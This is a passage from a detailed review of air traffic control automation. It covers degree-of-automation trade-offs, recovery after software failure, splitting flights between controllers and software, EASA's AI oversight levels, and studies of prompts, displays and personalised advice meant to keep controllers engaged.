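The main evidence comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), which combined the results of 18 experiments. It ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises when a system takes over later stages of a task, such as deciding instead of analysing, or leaves the person less control within a stage. With more automation, people did better at routine work and, less consistently, had a lower workload, but they had poorer situation awareness and coped worse when the automation failed.

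The harms seemed most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. A conflict probe only analyses information, so it falls on the safer side of that boundary. Software that suggests turns or sends them falls on the other side. If the boundary applies to air traffic control, a controller who approves each suggestion may already suffer much of the harm of near-full automation without getting all its benefits.

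Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the trade-off with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it. They had doubted it for some time. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list control-room studies going back to 1997, most from a simulator laboratory at Halden in Norway. In an earlier exchange, they argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just degree, so researchers cannot use results from simpler settings to predict how people will perform in a real control room.

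In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), where "DOA" stands for degree of automation, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the nuclear study was not a fair test. They objected that it used an unsuitable form of automation, did not measure routine performance, assessed awareness poorly and may have had too few participants to detect an effect. They also noted that the operators' own ratings partly supported the trade-off. These objections explain how the study could have missed a real effect, but they do not show that the effect exists among experts.

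Like nuclear operators, controllers are licensed professionals who know their system well and often work with colleagues. But a nuclear crew can often spend minutes or longer diagnosing a fault together, whereas one controller may have less than two minutes to find and solve a conflict. In that respect the job is closer to the laboratory tasks, in which one person at a display makes many quick, similar decisions. The trade-off is therefore more likely to apply to sudden conflicts than to failures that leave time to confer.

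The evidence from air traffic tasks fits this only loosely. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, students using less automation were quicker to resolve the conflicts it missed, and Sethumadhavan's novices showed a similar pattern. The retired controllers in NASA's 2015 tests lost little when software detected conflicts for them, but they still chose every solution, so the software was on the safer side of the boundary. No comparable study has tested working controllers at several degrees of automation on both sides of the boundary.

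Even if the trade-off is real, near-full automation can be safer overall if it fails rarely enough. In an invented example, a partly automated system has eight losses of separation per 10,000 hours of normal operation and one per hour while its software is down. A nearly fully automated system has two per 10,000 hours of normal operation and four per hour while its software is down. Near-full automation is then safer only if both systems are down for less than about two hours in 10,000.

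Nobody could easily establish such a figure before putting the software into use. The National Research Council warned that estimates of very high reliability are highly uncertain, and that software is harder to assess than hardware. If a beam holds under two similar loads, an engineer can assume it will hold under a load in between, but a program that works with two similar inputs may still fail with one between them.

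### Traffic beyond what people can take back

The losses from a failure also depend on how much traffic is in the air. An airline or a government that pays for near-full automation will usually want it to handle more flights. Once traffic exceeds what controllers can manage themselves, they cannot serve as a complete backup, however alert and well trained they are.

The National Research Council compared the time controllers need to recover from a failure with the time they have. Safety depends on the margin between the two. Automation is likely to lengthen the time needed by reducing controllers' awareness and skill, and it can shorten the time available by letting aircraft fly closer together. Denser traffic also leaves fewer safe solutions, and in the extreme case none.

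Homola's manual runs give some idea of what would happen if the resolution software failed but conflict detection kept working. With twice the normal traffic, losses of separation were about 30 times as frequent. Those participants had controlled the traffic by hand from the start, so someone taking over suddenly would probably do worse.

A total failure would be even harder to handle. If all the software stopped when every sector in a centre had 36 aircraft, and neighbouring centres immediately stopped sending flights, the average would take 20 minutes to fall to 18 per sector, assuming each flight spends 40 minutes in the centre's airspace. Closing a single sector would empty it faster, but the aircraft leaving it would enter other overloaded sectors.

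If conflicts started at the average rate in NASA's Maximum stage, a controller would face about seven in those 20 minutes, about the same as in normal Baseline work. The controller would face about 15 if conflicts had risen with the square of the traffic, which is more likely once the software stops arranging the flights. Neither figure makes recovery hopeless, but conflicts would be most frequent at the start, when the controller knows least about the traffic and has 630 pairs of aircraft to check.

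The controller would have to resume routine work at the same moment. If 36 aircraft are in the sector and each takes 15 minutes to cross it, an average of 2.4 leave every minute. If data link has also failed, the controller has to give each crew leaving the sector its next frequency by voice. An instruction and its reply averaged 11 seconds in Cardosi's recordings, so these exchanges alone would take about 26 seconds of each minute.

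### The Council's recommendations on recovery

The most demanding of the National Research Council's six recommendations on recovery in 1998 was that recovery should not depend on skills that are likely to degrade. A plan in which controllers go back to separating all the traffic by hand does not meet this standard if they have spent years supervising software. Controllers could keep the skill through regular practice, which the Council also advised, or designers could provide a simpler task for emergencies. For example, each flight's computer could store a safe level and holding point for the crew to use if the ground system failed. Controllers would then need to know and practise one short procedure.

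The Council also wanted research on how people respond to rare emergencies, including how to apply simulator results to real work, since participants in simulators expect trouble. It asked for studies of how skill affects response times and analyses of cases in which two people or systems receive contradictory information. Human factors specialists were to help develop and test the recovery procedures.

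The other four recommendations concerned models. The Council wanted planners to be able to predict how recovery would work in dense airspace without fixed routes, how the risk of collision changes with the number of losses of separation, and how controllers and teams respond to emergencies. The models were to include the benefits of automation, such as lower workload and better displays, as well as the loss of awareness and skill. The Council warned policy makers to choose the response time in such a model carefully, because a plan built on the median time is too optimistic for half of all responses.

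### Fallbacks when the software stops

The simplest safeguard is to limit traffic to what controllers can handle without the software. This gives up much of the extra capacity, and the limit may have to be close to today's traffic, since losses in the 2012 simulation tripled in the Minimum stage with only four more aircraft per sector. Some gain would remain. The National Research Council pointed out that automation can increase capacity without packing aircraft more tightly if it spreads them more evenly, so that fewer arrive at the same place and time. The software would also help controllers with the traffic they already have.

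A centre that wants to handle more traffic than that needs independent backup software. Erzberger's design already has a second layer, TSAFE, for late conflicts. The 2010 version also included a separate communications channel for urgent instructions, so that a fault in the normal data link would not stop both layers from sending instructions.

How much such a backup improves reliability depends largely on shared faults. If two programs are each down for one hour in 1,000 and fail independently, both will be down for one hour in a million. If they also share a power supply or a source of position data that is down for one hour in 10,000, both will be down about 100 times as often. The National Research Council gives the example of a construction worker who cut the power supply to New York's approach control centre with a digger, which no analyst was likely to have predicted.

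A backup must also keep aircraft apart for long enough. TSAFE's turns do so for only a few minutes. If the main software has failed, it can't give the aircraft new routes afterwards, so each turn leaves the controller with another aircraft off course. To cover the 20 minutes in the example, the backup would need to guide aircraft back to their routes or to safe levels without help.

With *staged reduction*, a centre reduces traffic in steps while some of the automation still works. If the resolution software fails, conflict detection and data link can continue, and controllers can solve the conflicts the detection software lists while departures stop and neighbouring centres hold their flights. The centre reopens sectors to normal traffic only when controllers or restored software can manage it. This works best when a failure comes with warning or affects only part of the system. A sudden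 power cut leaves no time for stages. A gradual loss of accuracy may go unnoticed until it causes trouble, so the software has to check its own performance and start the reduction early.

Managers may find it hard to decide when to stop departures. Stopping them at the first sign of trouble would delay many flights for faults that turn out harmless, but waiting would use up the minutes the plan depends on. A centre could decide in advance what would trigger a stop, then test that trigger in a simulator with double traffic by switching off parts of the software without warning. None of the NASA simulations described here included a complete shutdown of that kind.

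## Dividing the work so that controllers keep controlling

Backup software and traffic limits reduce what a controller has to do after a failure. Designers can also keep controllers separating some aircraft during normal operation, by dividing either the tasks or the flights between the controller and the software.

### By task or by flight

In a split by task, software does the same part of the job for every aircraft. For example, it might detect all conflicts and leave the controller to solve them. In a split by flight, software does the whole job for some aircraft and the controller does it for the rest.

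De Rooij argues that splitting work by task tends to duplicate it, because a controller who has to judge whether a suggested turn is safe may need to study the traffic as closely as if choosing the turn unaided. Splitting work by flight avoids this. It also fits a principle de Rooij takes from Young and Stanton, that designers should automate a function only when software can do it without a person. The Maastricht centre hopes to do this for routine flights.

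Suppose a sector contains twelve aircraft, which make 66 pairs. Flights 1 to 8 are level, 9 and 10 are climbing, and 11 and 12 are descending. Three conflicts are developing. Flights 1 and 2 are on crossing paths at the same level, flight 9 will climb through the level of flight 3, and flights 11 and 12 are converging. Suppose also, for the table, that the controller deals with any *mixed conflict*, in which the controller runs one aircraft and the software runs the other.

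| Controller's work | Software detects, controller solves | Software takes all eight level flights | Software takes the level flights except flight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights to handle | 12 | 4 | 5 |
| Conflicts to find | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Conflicts to solve | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Mixed conflicts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed pairs | 0 | 32 | 35 |

When the work is split by task, the software does all the looking for conflicts and the controller solves every one it finds. Controllers stay in practice at choosing solutions, though in NASA's 2015 tests they planned less when software found the conflicts. This split does not help them notice a conflict that the software misses.

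Under either split by flight, the controller finds conflicts, solves them and checks the results, so all the skills get some practice. Giving flight 3 to the controller removes the only mixed conflict, even though the number of mixed pairs rises. But the sorting depends on predictions, so the controller could still face a mixed conflict if flight 4 turns to avoid a storm and heads towards flight 10. If the software stops working, the controller has to take over seven unfamiliar aircraft at once.

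De Rooij has some evidence on how long that might take. Ten controllers looked for conflicts in simplified still pictures of traffic, and one or two software-run aircraft then appeared in each. The time the controllers took to detect conflicts depended mostly on the number of new aircraft rather than the total.

*Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) considers three ways to resolve the mixed conflicts that sorting fails to prevent, in which the controller handles one aircraft and the software handles the other. In the first, the controller solves the conflict by hand or gives the second aircraft to the software as well. In the second, the software proposes a solution, although earlier research found controllers reluctant to accept such proposals. In the third, the software steers its own aircraft around the controller's,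 which saves the controller work but may rule out the best solution if that requires moving the controller's aircraft.

### Letting controllers choose their flights

De Rooij first let Maastricht controllers decide which flights to give to the software. Six controllers each worked the same 95-minute simulation of two combined sectors, with 15 to 30 aircraft at a time. The display showed a suggestion for whether the controller or the software should take each flight. Each controller's suggestions followed a different rule, based for example on the flight's planned change in altitude or the sector it entered first. Controllers could ignore the suggestions and reassign a flight at any time. The software kept its own aircraft apart by changing their altitudes, and the controller resolved any conflict between one of the software's aircraft and one of their own.

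Most of the controllers largely ignored the suggestions. Together they controlled flights for only 23% of the flying time but gave 51% of the instructions. They often took a flight from the software for less than a minute, typically to give it a shortcut that the software could not. Controllers did not report a lower workload when the software handled more of the flights, perhaps because they still did so much of the active work. Workload was low anyway, since nobody had to use the radio.

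The controllers said they paid less attention to the flights they had delegated, although they knew they were still responsible for them. A short-term conflict alert surprised one controller, who had not noticed an automated flight coming out of "a sea of blue aircraft" (blue marked the software's flights). All six rated their awareness as "okay", the middle of the scale, and they generally thought the automation had made it somewhat worse. Another controller, who had delegated nearly everything for an hour, took back many flights as a "test of the automation", though De Rooij suspected the reason was boredom.

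Three of the six controllers rejected dividing flights by sector. They all wanted to keep complex climbing and descending flights, and strongly preferred to give simple overflights to the software.

To sort flights automatically, a centre needs a measure of how complex each one is. De Rooij had 15 Maastricht controllers rate 36 flights shown on still radar pictures. The controllers largely agreed on which other aircraft made a flight complex, mostly those that would share its altitudes and pass within 10 nautical miles of it. A sorting rule may therefore not need adjusting for each controller.

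### Two fixed divisions compared

In the last and most realistic experiment, de Rooij fixed the division of flights between software and controllers in advance. Fourteen Maastricht controllers, all licensed for the Brussels sectors, worked the same 25 minutes of traffic twice. The traffic came from radar data for a Saturday in September 2023, with 25 to 35 aircraft at a time. The software controlled about half of the flights, and controllers could not take them over.

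In the *flow-based* division, the software handled flights due to change altitude by less than 5,000 feet, as well as arrivals and departures at Amsterdam. For the *interaction-based* division, de Rooij simulated the traffic beforehand to find flights that would come close to each other, then assigned each such group entirely to the controller or entirely to the software. Half of the controllers started with the flow-based division and half with the interaction-based one.

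| Result | Flow-based | Interaction-based |
|---|---|---|
| Flights run by the controller, first 20 minutes | 48% | 45% |
| Flights run by the controller, last 5 minutes | 63% | 46% |
| Altitude instructions per controller, first 20 minutes | 33 | 41 |
| Short-term conflict alerts, all controllers | 8 | 0 |
| Controllers who disliked the division "a great deal" | 5 | 0 |

Nine controllers preferred the interaction-based division, two preferred the flow-based one, and three had no preference. A tool that shows how close two aircraft will pass was in use for about 18 pairs per run under both divisions. As intended, significantly fewer of these were mixed pairs under the interaction-based division, which kept interacting flights together.

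Most of the eight conflict alerts under the flow-based division occurred because the software's rules left out a local agreement on how early Amsterdam arrivals must descend. The software brought these arrivals down late, into the path of a westbound flight that the controller was handling. Under the interaction-based division, controllers handled the Amsterdam traffic themselves and descended it in time. The alerts are therefore weaker evidence against the flow-based division than they seem, although that division did expose controllers to the fault in the software.

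The effect on workload is also unclear. Controllers reported a significantly higher workload under the flow-based division only in the last five minutes, when it left them with many more flights. This difference came entirely from the group that had started with that division. The interaction-based division required more altitude instructions, but controllers did not find it harder, and the extra instructions may even help them keep their skills. The total distance flown was about the same under both divisions.

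Eye tracking showed that controllers looked mainly at their own flights, and the pattern was clearer when interacting flights stayed together. This is efficient as long as the software works, but keeping the two groups of flights apart may leave controllers knowing less about the aircraft they would have to take over.

De Rooij did not set out to test such takeovers and assumed that the software would not fail. One small, unplanned failure occurred in the flow-based runs, when an aircraft under software control did not make a climb the software had ordered. Most controllers seemed surprised and could not immediately tell whether the software, the pilot or the simulator was at fault. The experiments therefore support splitting the work by flight to keep controllers active, but give little reason to expect that controllers would take over the software's flights faster if it failed.

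### Changing the division during a shift

A fixed division of work may suit only part of a shift. With *adaptable* automation, the controller decides when to change the division. In de Rooij's first experiment, which used this approach, controllers based their choices mainly on the surrounding traffic and the type of flight. Only two of the six said they considered their own workload, so controllers may not use such a system to even out busy and quiet periods.

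Choosing which tasks to delegate also takes effort. De Rooij cites evidence that people keep interesting tasks for themselves even when software would do them better. That bias could reduce efficiency somewhat, but it might help preserve skill. A controller could still delegate almost everything. De Rooij reports that Rieth and colleagues, in a 2024 study with 126 professional controllers, favoured adaptable automation over a fixed level because it leaves the operator actively in control.

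With *adaptive* automation, the system changes the level of automation. It may do this when the controller's decisions get worse or when there are signs of high mental workload. De Rooij describes a 2019 study in which Di Flumeri and colleagues recorded professional controllers' brain activity with scalp electrodes, tracked their eyes, and reconsidered the level of automation every five minutes. The controllers performed better and were more satisfied. But the system had only two levels to choose from, so it often did too much or too little.

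Five minutes between checks is a long time in a busy sector. If workload jumps at a random moment, the next check comes two and a half minutes later on average. By comparison, software in NASA's 2012 design took over late conflicts with two minutes left. More frequent checks would allow a faster response but could cause more switches and therefore more mode confusion.

Adaptive automation also tends to take work away when traffic is heavy, which is when controllers in the FAA's monitoring study were slowest to answer questions about the traffic. The software could instead take over only routine actions at those times, such as radio frequency changes, while the controller kept choosing the turns. This would fit research cited by de Rooij, which found adaptive automation works best for gathering information and carrying out actions, and less well for analysis and decisions.

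A third option is to schedule periods of manual control, as Bainbridge suggested for process plants. Because the switch happens at a set time, managers can reduce traffic beforehand and the controller can prepare. None of the experiments described here measured how such a schedule affects controllers' awareness or skill, so the case for it depends on the general argument that people keep skills they use.

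Each manual period lowers capacity and begins with a changeover. Maastricht controllers already go through a similar changeover when they relieve a colleague. According to de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, the briefing takes no more than a minute or two and covers matters such as weather and flights that need extra attention. Software would have to provide an equally useful briefing. In a sector with four conflicts an hour, a half-hour manual period gives the controller only about two to solve, so a centre could instead schedule a certain number of conflicts per week.

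Splitting by flight allows a gentler version, in which the controller in the twelve-aircraft example might handle ten flights instead of five for half an hour. De Rooij also suggests that the controller should always handle a minimum share of the flights, even if that means taking some simple ones. This would provide regular practice without a timetable and limit how much a controller could delegate.

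### Same tools, different styles

Controllers who can choose how much to delegate may choose very differently. De Rooij cites a 1994 experiment in which some controllers gave every second aircraft to the software, while others decided based on their own workload. NASA found a similar spread in the Maximum stage of its 2012 simulation, when software solved routine conflicts for all aircraft. *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team in Simulated NextGen* (Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues, 2013) compared how the five sector controllers worked over six 40-minute runs.

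All five could send a new route or altitude before the software acted, and could type a command to stop it from sending conflict solutions to a particular aircraft. Of the 558 changes that dealt with a detected conflict, the software sent 288 without controller involvement. The controllers blocked it from sending solutions to an aircraft 100 times, for an average of just under two minutes.

The controller of sector 38 acted before the software most often, blocked it most often, and reported the highest workload, though it was still moderate. In a questionnaire, this controller wrote that they did not always trust the software's solutions and "never like the TSAFE resolutions", the turns TSAFE issued for late conflicts. The controller of sector 49 let the software solve most conflicts, never rated workload above 2 on a six-point scale, and said that each tool had either reduced the workload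 or increased awareness.

The sectors probably explain some of this. Sector 38 was narrow, while aircraft spent longest in sector 49, which gave its controller more time and space. Each sector had only one controller, so the simulation can't fully separate a person's style from the traffic. But traffic doesn't explain everything, because sector 79 had the largest share of climbing and descending flights, yet its controller left more to the software than the controller of sector 38 did.

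Controllers had another reason to step in besides distrust. Controllers of three sectors, including the one who relied most on the software, objected that its late solutions were always turns. They would sometimes have stopped a climb instead, which they considered simpler.

The safety results do not show which style was better, because Cabrall and colleagues traced both losses of separation in this stage to faults in the simulation. One was caused by a simulated pilot who ignored an instruction, and the other by a badly designed traffic scenario. But over several years, these styles would give controllers very different amounts of practice.

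### How European rules grade the human role

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, classifies aviation AI systems by their relationship with the people who use them. It describes four levels in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026).

| EASA level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with the user and no link to decisions |
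| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

On EASA's scale, an AI tool that suggests a turn would be at level 1, and one that sends the turn while a controller oversees it would be at level 2. Software that ran a sector at night with nobody at the display would be at level 3. Europe's air traffic master plan numbers its levels differently, and at its level 3 a person still supervises the automation's decisions.

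EASA (2024) extended the guidance to level 2 in the second issue of its concept paper on AI, published in March 2024. In June 2026 the agency released a proposed third issue, which adds level 3, and took comments until 12 August. At level 3, according to the announcement by EASA (2026), the user may be at a remote location or not present at all.

The rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that they cover levels 1 and 2, and that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to build them into the rules for each part of aviation. The September conference paper still described the specifications as a proposal.

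In that paper, EASA says oversight takes more than putting a human "in the loop". The person needs a clear and workable role, including training, responsibility, alerts, and ways to override the system and to recover. The agency suggests that authorities ask whether the role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, and who remains responsible when automation is advanced. It also wants evidence that a system works in abnormal conditions, and monitoring for misuse and declining performance once it is in service.

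The conference paper sets no minimum warning time for a takeover and no minimum amount of manual practice. An applicant would have to show that the controller's role is workable, which would be difficult for the systems described here because the Delft experiments and NASA's 2012 simulation did not test takeovers after a failure.

EASA's levels also describe who makes a decision, but do not measure how much of the work a person still does. A controller who separates half of the aircraft by hand while software handles the rest could be working with a level 2 system, and so could one who only watches. The first would have much more chance to stay in practice, so an authority would have to ask separately how flights and tasks are divided.

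## Displays, prompts and advice that keep controllers engaged

A centre can also change what controllers see or which prompts they have to answer, without changing how work is divided between them and the software. This might keep controllers thinking about the traffic the software handles, or make the software's mistakes easier to catch.

### Questions during supervision

Researchers usually ask controllers questions about the traffic to measure their awareness, but Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022), in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, used questions to try to maintain it. Software controlled the traffic in a simulated sector while a person supervised. About every 100 seconds, a yes-or-no question appeared in a box beside the radar display. The person had 30 seconds to answer, and the box kept a running score. One set of questions was mostly about the present, such as whether a certain flight was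 a heavy aircraft. A harder set also required looking ahead, such as judging how soon a conflict would become critical. To answer, people had to find and compare aircraft, so they did a little of the thinking that the software had taken over.

The participants were eight students and staff from Delft's aerospace faculty who knew the simulator but were not professional controllers. The sector held about 12 aircraft, all at one altitude, and the traffic moved at twice normal speed. The software failed after either 7 or 29 minutes. An alarm sounded, the questions stopped, and the participant had to separate the traffic by hand for about four minutes, with four conflicts to solve.

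Workload rose sharply after the failure, but one minute later participants rated it significantly lower if they had been answering the harder questions. The increase in workload from supervising to controlling was smallest when they had answered those questions for 29 minutes. A smaller increase could mean that the takeover was easier or that supervising had been busier, as the harder questions took longer to answer.

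The participants controlled the traffic no better after the harder questions. Nobody lost separation in any run, and the number of instructions and the time spent with a conflict alert showing did not differ significantly. Every run included questions of some kind, so the experiment cannot show that asking questions is better than asking none. The alarm also signalled when to take over, so participants did not have to notice the failure.

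Kim and colleagues doubted that the tool would suit real operations. It distracts the controller, does not explain what the automation is doing and gives no practice at controlling. They thought it might work better in training, where questions could direct a trainee's attention while software demonstrated the task.

If such questions do keep people engaged, they may have helped the retired controllers in NASA's 2015 tests, who answered a question every three minutes, keep up with the traffic. Controllers who aren't questioned could lose more awareness than the controllers in those tests did.

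Questions on a timer don't take into account what the controller has already checked. An eye tracker could provide that information. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) reports that cues based on where military commanders were looking improved their performance in a simulated drone command centre and made their visual search more efficient. Kim's *Enhancement of Air Traffic Controller's Task Engagement for Smooth Transition* describes the MINIMA project, which explored live measures of controllers' attention for a similar purpose. A cue could point out aircraft that a controller had not looked at for several minutes. Because it would not depend on the software predicting a conflict, it could help with conflicts the software misses. But commanding drones is a different job from controlling air traffic, and a controller can look at two aircraft without comparing their paths.

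### Checking a proposal against the safe headings and speeds

The Solution Space Diagram, which Delft researchers also tried in novice training, marks a selected aircraft's unsafe headings and speeds with triangles. When software proposes a manoeuvre, the controller can find it as a single point in the diagram. For a proposed right turn of 20 degrees, the controller can see whether the point is clear of the triangles, by how much, and whether a turn of 10 degrees would be enough. On an ordinary radar display, the controller would have to estimate the paths of all the nearby aircraft to judge this.

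The check depends on the accuracy of the diagram's data. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, tested whether people could detect advice based on a wrong position. The radar display in their simulation was correct, but the diagram and the advice used positions that the aircraft broadcast. In some runs, one aircraft's broadcast position lagged 7.5 nautical miles behind its real one. Field studies have found errors of this size. The wrong advice then looked safe in the diagram because both used the same wrong position.

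Suppose the aircraft with the faulty position is 20 miles away and flying at right angles to the line between it and the selected aircraft. In terms of relative motion, its triangle should extend about 14 degrees to either side of that line. The error shifts the triangle by arctan(7.5 ÷ 20), or about 21 degrees, so a direct collision course appears to lie about 7 degrees outside the triangle. Because the error is larger than the 5-mile minimum separation, a collision course would look clear at any distance. The shift shrinks to less than 9 degrees at 50 miles, and beyond that distance, according to Borst and colleagues, people can no longer see it by inspecting the diagram.

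The 16 participants were students and staff who already knew the diagram, and their training had included examples of the error. Each received 16 proposals, six of which were wrong. The software carried out each proposal after 30 seconds unless the participant rejected it. To catch the error, participants had to notice that a triangle did not point towards its aircraft. Half of them had an extra aid that highlighted a triangle's aircraft when they clicked on the triangle, and an aircraft's triangle when they pointed at the aircraft.

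In complex traffic, participants with the extra aid were significantly better at identifying the faulty aircraft and explaining the error. However, they did not reject significantly more proposals. Both groups often accepted wrong proposals, and one person in each group accepted all of them.

The simulator's rules partly explain this. Participants could steer an aircraft by hand only after the software had made a proposal for it. Many therefore accepted the proposal to gain control and then changed it, so accepting a proposal did not always mean agreeing with it. Both groups had the diagram, so the results can't show how it compares with an ordinary radar display.

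Most of the participants with the extra aid used it to look for their own solutions and work around the automation. Borst and colleagues saw a dilemma in this, because a display that reveals every safe option helps people judge the software's proposal but also gives them more reasons to prefer something else. Some disagreement may help keep controllers engaged, since someone who prefers a different safe turn has at least studied the traffic. But it also requires extra time and extra instructions, which may be too much for a busy sector.

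### Advice that copies the controller

Other researchers have tried to reduce disagreement by making the software's advice resemble the controller's own decisions. In the European MUFASA project, Westin and colleagues recorded controllers' solutions and later presented them as automated advice, which let them test this idea without building software that could imitate a controller (Westin, 2017, *Strategic Conformance*).

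Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first solved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios. About two weeks later they worked on the same scenarios again, which the researchers had disguised by rotating the airspace and renaming its points. This time the controllers were given suggested solutions. Half were replays of the controller's own solution, and half were a colleague's different solution that also kept the aircraft apart. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion, and said afterwards that they had not recognised their own work.

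Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, taking 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9 seconds for their colleagues'.

Surprisingly, controllers rejected a quarter of their own solutions. A follow-up test with five experienced controllers did not support prejudice against machines as the explanation. In questionnaires they preferred human advice, but they behaved much the same whether they believed the advice came from a person or a computer.

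A more likely reason is that controllers do not always solve the same conflict in the same way. When Westin compared repeated solutions, controllers were consistent about broad choices, such as which aircraft should pass behind the other, but not about details such as the direction and size of a turn. An exact replay of a controller's earlier solution may therefore differ from what that controller would choose now.

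The display can also change a controller's preferences. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* reports a test in which nine trainees accepted advice more often when it matched their own earlier solutions, but the difference was not significant. They had produced those solutions with a simpler version of the safe-manoeuvre diagram. With the full version they made more speed changes, so advice based on their old solutions may no longer have matched how they worked.

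### Whether acceptance means better judgement

The controllers in Westin's experiment had been told that the advice would always solve the conflict, and it did, so they could safely accept it without checking. The results therefore cannot show whether matching advice helped them judge a solution quickly or only made the solution feel familiar.

Controllers do not always seem to have checked the advice carefully. They accepted 74.6% of it in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic, and Westin suspected that time pressure had cut their evaluation short. The simulation ran at four times normal speed, which must have added to the pressure.

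An overall acceptance rate can hide a serious increase in over-reliance. Suppose software makes 1,000 proposals, 20 of them unsafe, and matching raises acceptance of the sound ones from 57% to 75%. The table gives two invented outcomes for the unsafe proposals.

| | No matching | Matching, controllers still check | Matching, controllers check less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals accepted | 559 of 980 | 735 of 980 | 735 of 980 |
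| Unsafe proposals accepted | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Overall acceptance | 56.3% | 73.9% | 74.3% |

Controllers accept twice as many unsafe proposals in the last column as in the one before it, but the overall acceptance rates differ by less than half a percentage point. Researchers would have to include unsafe advice and count how often controllers accept it separately to tell the two outcomes apart.

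Software that copies a controller may also copy their bad habits. If a controller regularly leaves too little room when descending one aircraft past another, the software will propose the same thing, and the proposal will look right to them. A colleague's solution is less likely to contain the same mistake, and the controller may check it more carefully because it is unfamiliar.

Westin warns that matching can raise trust regardless of how well a system performs, and calls this an ethical concern. He also suggests that matching may be most useful while controllers are getting used to a new aid.

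### Explaining machine-learned advice

The European MAHALO project extended this work to machine learning and added explanations. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and had usable data from 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised software that handled the routine work and proposed a turn for one conflict in each run.

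The advice was tailored to the individual controller, based on a group of controllers, or optimised to keep aircraft apart with little detour, regardless of what controllers preferred. The researchers trained the group model on the recorded solutions. They had too little data to train a reliable model of each controller, so they based the individual advice on patterns in that controller's solutions.

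| Trial and scenario | Separation the optimised advice aimed for | Advice that controllers agreed with most |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | 6.6 miles | Optimised |
| Italy, B | 7.7 miles | Depended on the explanation |
| Sweden, A | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 miles | Personal and group |

Personal advice did well in Sweden, but optimised advice did better in one of the Italian scenarios. This seems partly due to how much room controllers like to leave between aircraft. Those whose usual distance was close to the optimised target generally responded better to that advice. The optimised advice also came early in the Italian runs and late in the Swedish ones, so the two groups received quite different kinds of optimised advice.

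The explanations came in three versions: a line showing the proposed heading, the line with the safe-manoeuvre diagram, or both with text giving the intended separation. More explanation had no significant overall effect, and in some cases lowered agreement. A controller who normally leaves 7 miles may accept a heading shown only as a line, but object after reading that the intended separation is 10.5 miles.

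Westin and colleagues argue that an explanation should help controllers decide whether advice is suitable, even if they then reject it. By that standard, lower acceptance could be a success, but the trials did not test this with deliberately unsafe advice. *Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* reports another null result. Sixteen people used either a display that stated the factors in the software's reasoning or one that let them infer those factors, and the groups did not differ significantly in acceptance, workload or frustration.

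Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, turned MAHALO's results into guidelines. They advise against making agreement with the controller the main aim, because that could make the system less efficient. They consider explanations most valuable when the controller and the software disagree, and conclude that a system doing the right thing does not need to be transparent.

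That conclusion is hard to apply to supervision, because the controller's job is to check whether the system is doing the right thing. If explanations appeared only after a disagreement, the controller would get no help when both were wrong in the same way. The MAHALO controllers seem to have understood this risk. According to CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, they were open to using the system but reluctant to accept every solution without inspecting it first.

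Software can also withhold advice until the controller needs it. *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* describes a system that offers advice only after a controller has made too many decisions that complicate their own traffic. Controllers would then work unaided much of the time, which should give them more practice than constant advice would.

### Following what an agent plans to do

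Controllers who supervise an agent that runs a whole sector need to follow many decisions at once. For *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching Project Bluebird's agents Hawk and Falcon. For a selected flight, the display marked the other aircraft that limited the agent's choices. It also listed recent clearances and, for Falcon, drew the planned paths.

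This helped controllers diagnose poor decisions. In one case, Hawk treated a faster aircraft behind another as a risk, although it was catching up at only 12 knots, or one mile every five minutes. In another, controllers could see that Hawk had kept an aircraft on assigned headings for too long, but they couldn't see why. They found Falcon's plans useful but harder to interpret, because the display included so many other flights.

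Controllers also became more negative about an agent when it repeatedly failed to plan early, so their trust followed its performance, as it should. These findings are preliminary. The participants only watched and commented, and Procter and colleagues did not test whether the display would help a controller take over.

Bluebird's third agent, Mallard, keeps a record that controllers can replay afterwards. Kent and colleagues designed the record to link each conflict to the remedy Mallard chose and the resulting change of plan. A whole watch could use such replays to learn from a failure that only one controller had seen. The replays would not help during the failure, because nobody would have time to go through them.

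### Why few studies include a surprise

Most of these studies measured acceptance, workload or awareness, in sessions that lasted a few hours at most. The few that included failures made them easier to anticipate than real failures. Kim's participants heard an alarm, and those who used the safe-manoeuvre diagram knew that position errors could occur. No experiment gave controllers an aid for months, let them get used to it being right, and then made it fail without warning.

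Such a test needs many people, because only the first failure is a surprise, so each controller provides only one result. If half of controllers recovered in time with an ordinary display and three-quarters did with a better one, researchers would need about 58 controllers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That makes 116 in total, more than three times as many as took part in MAHALO.

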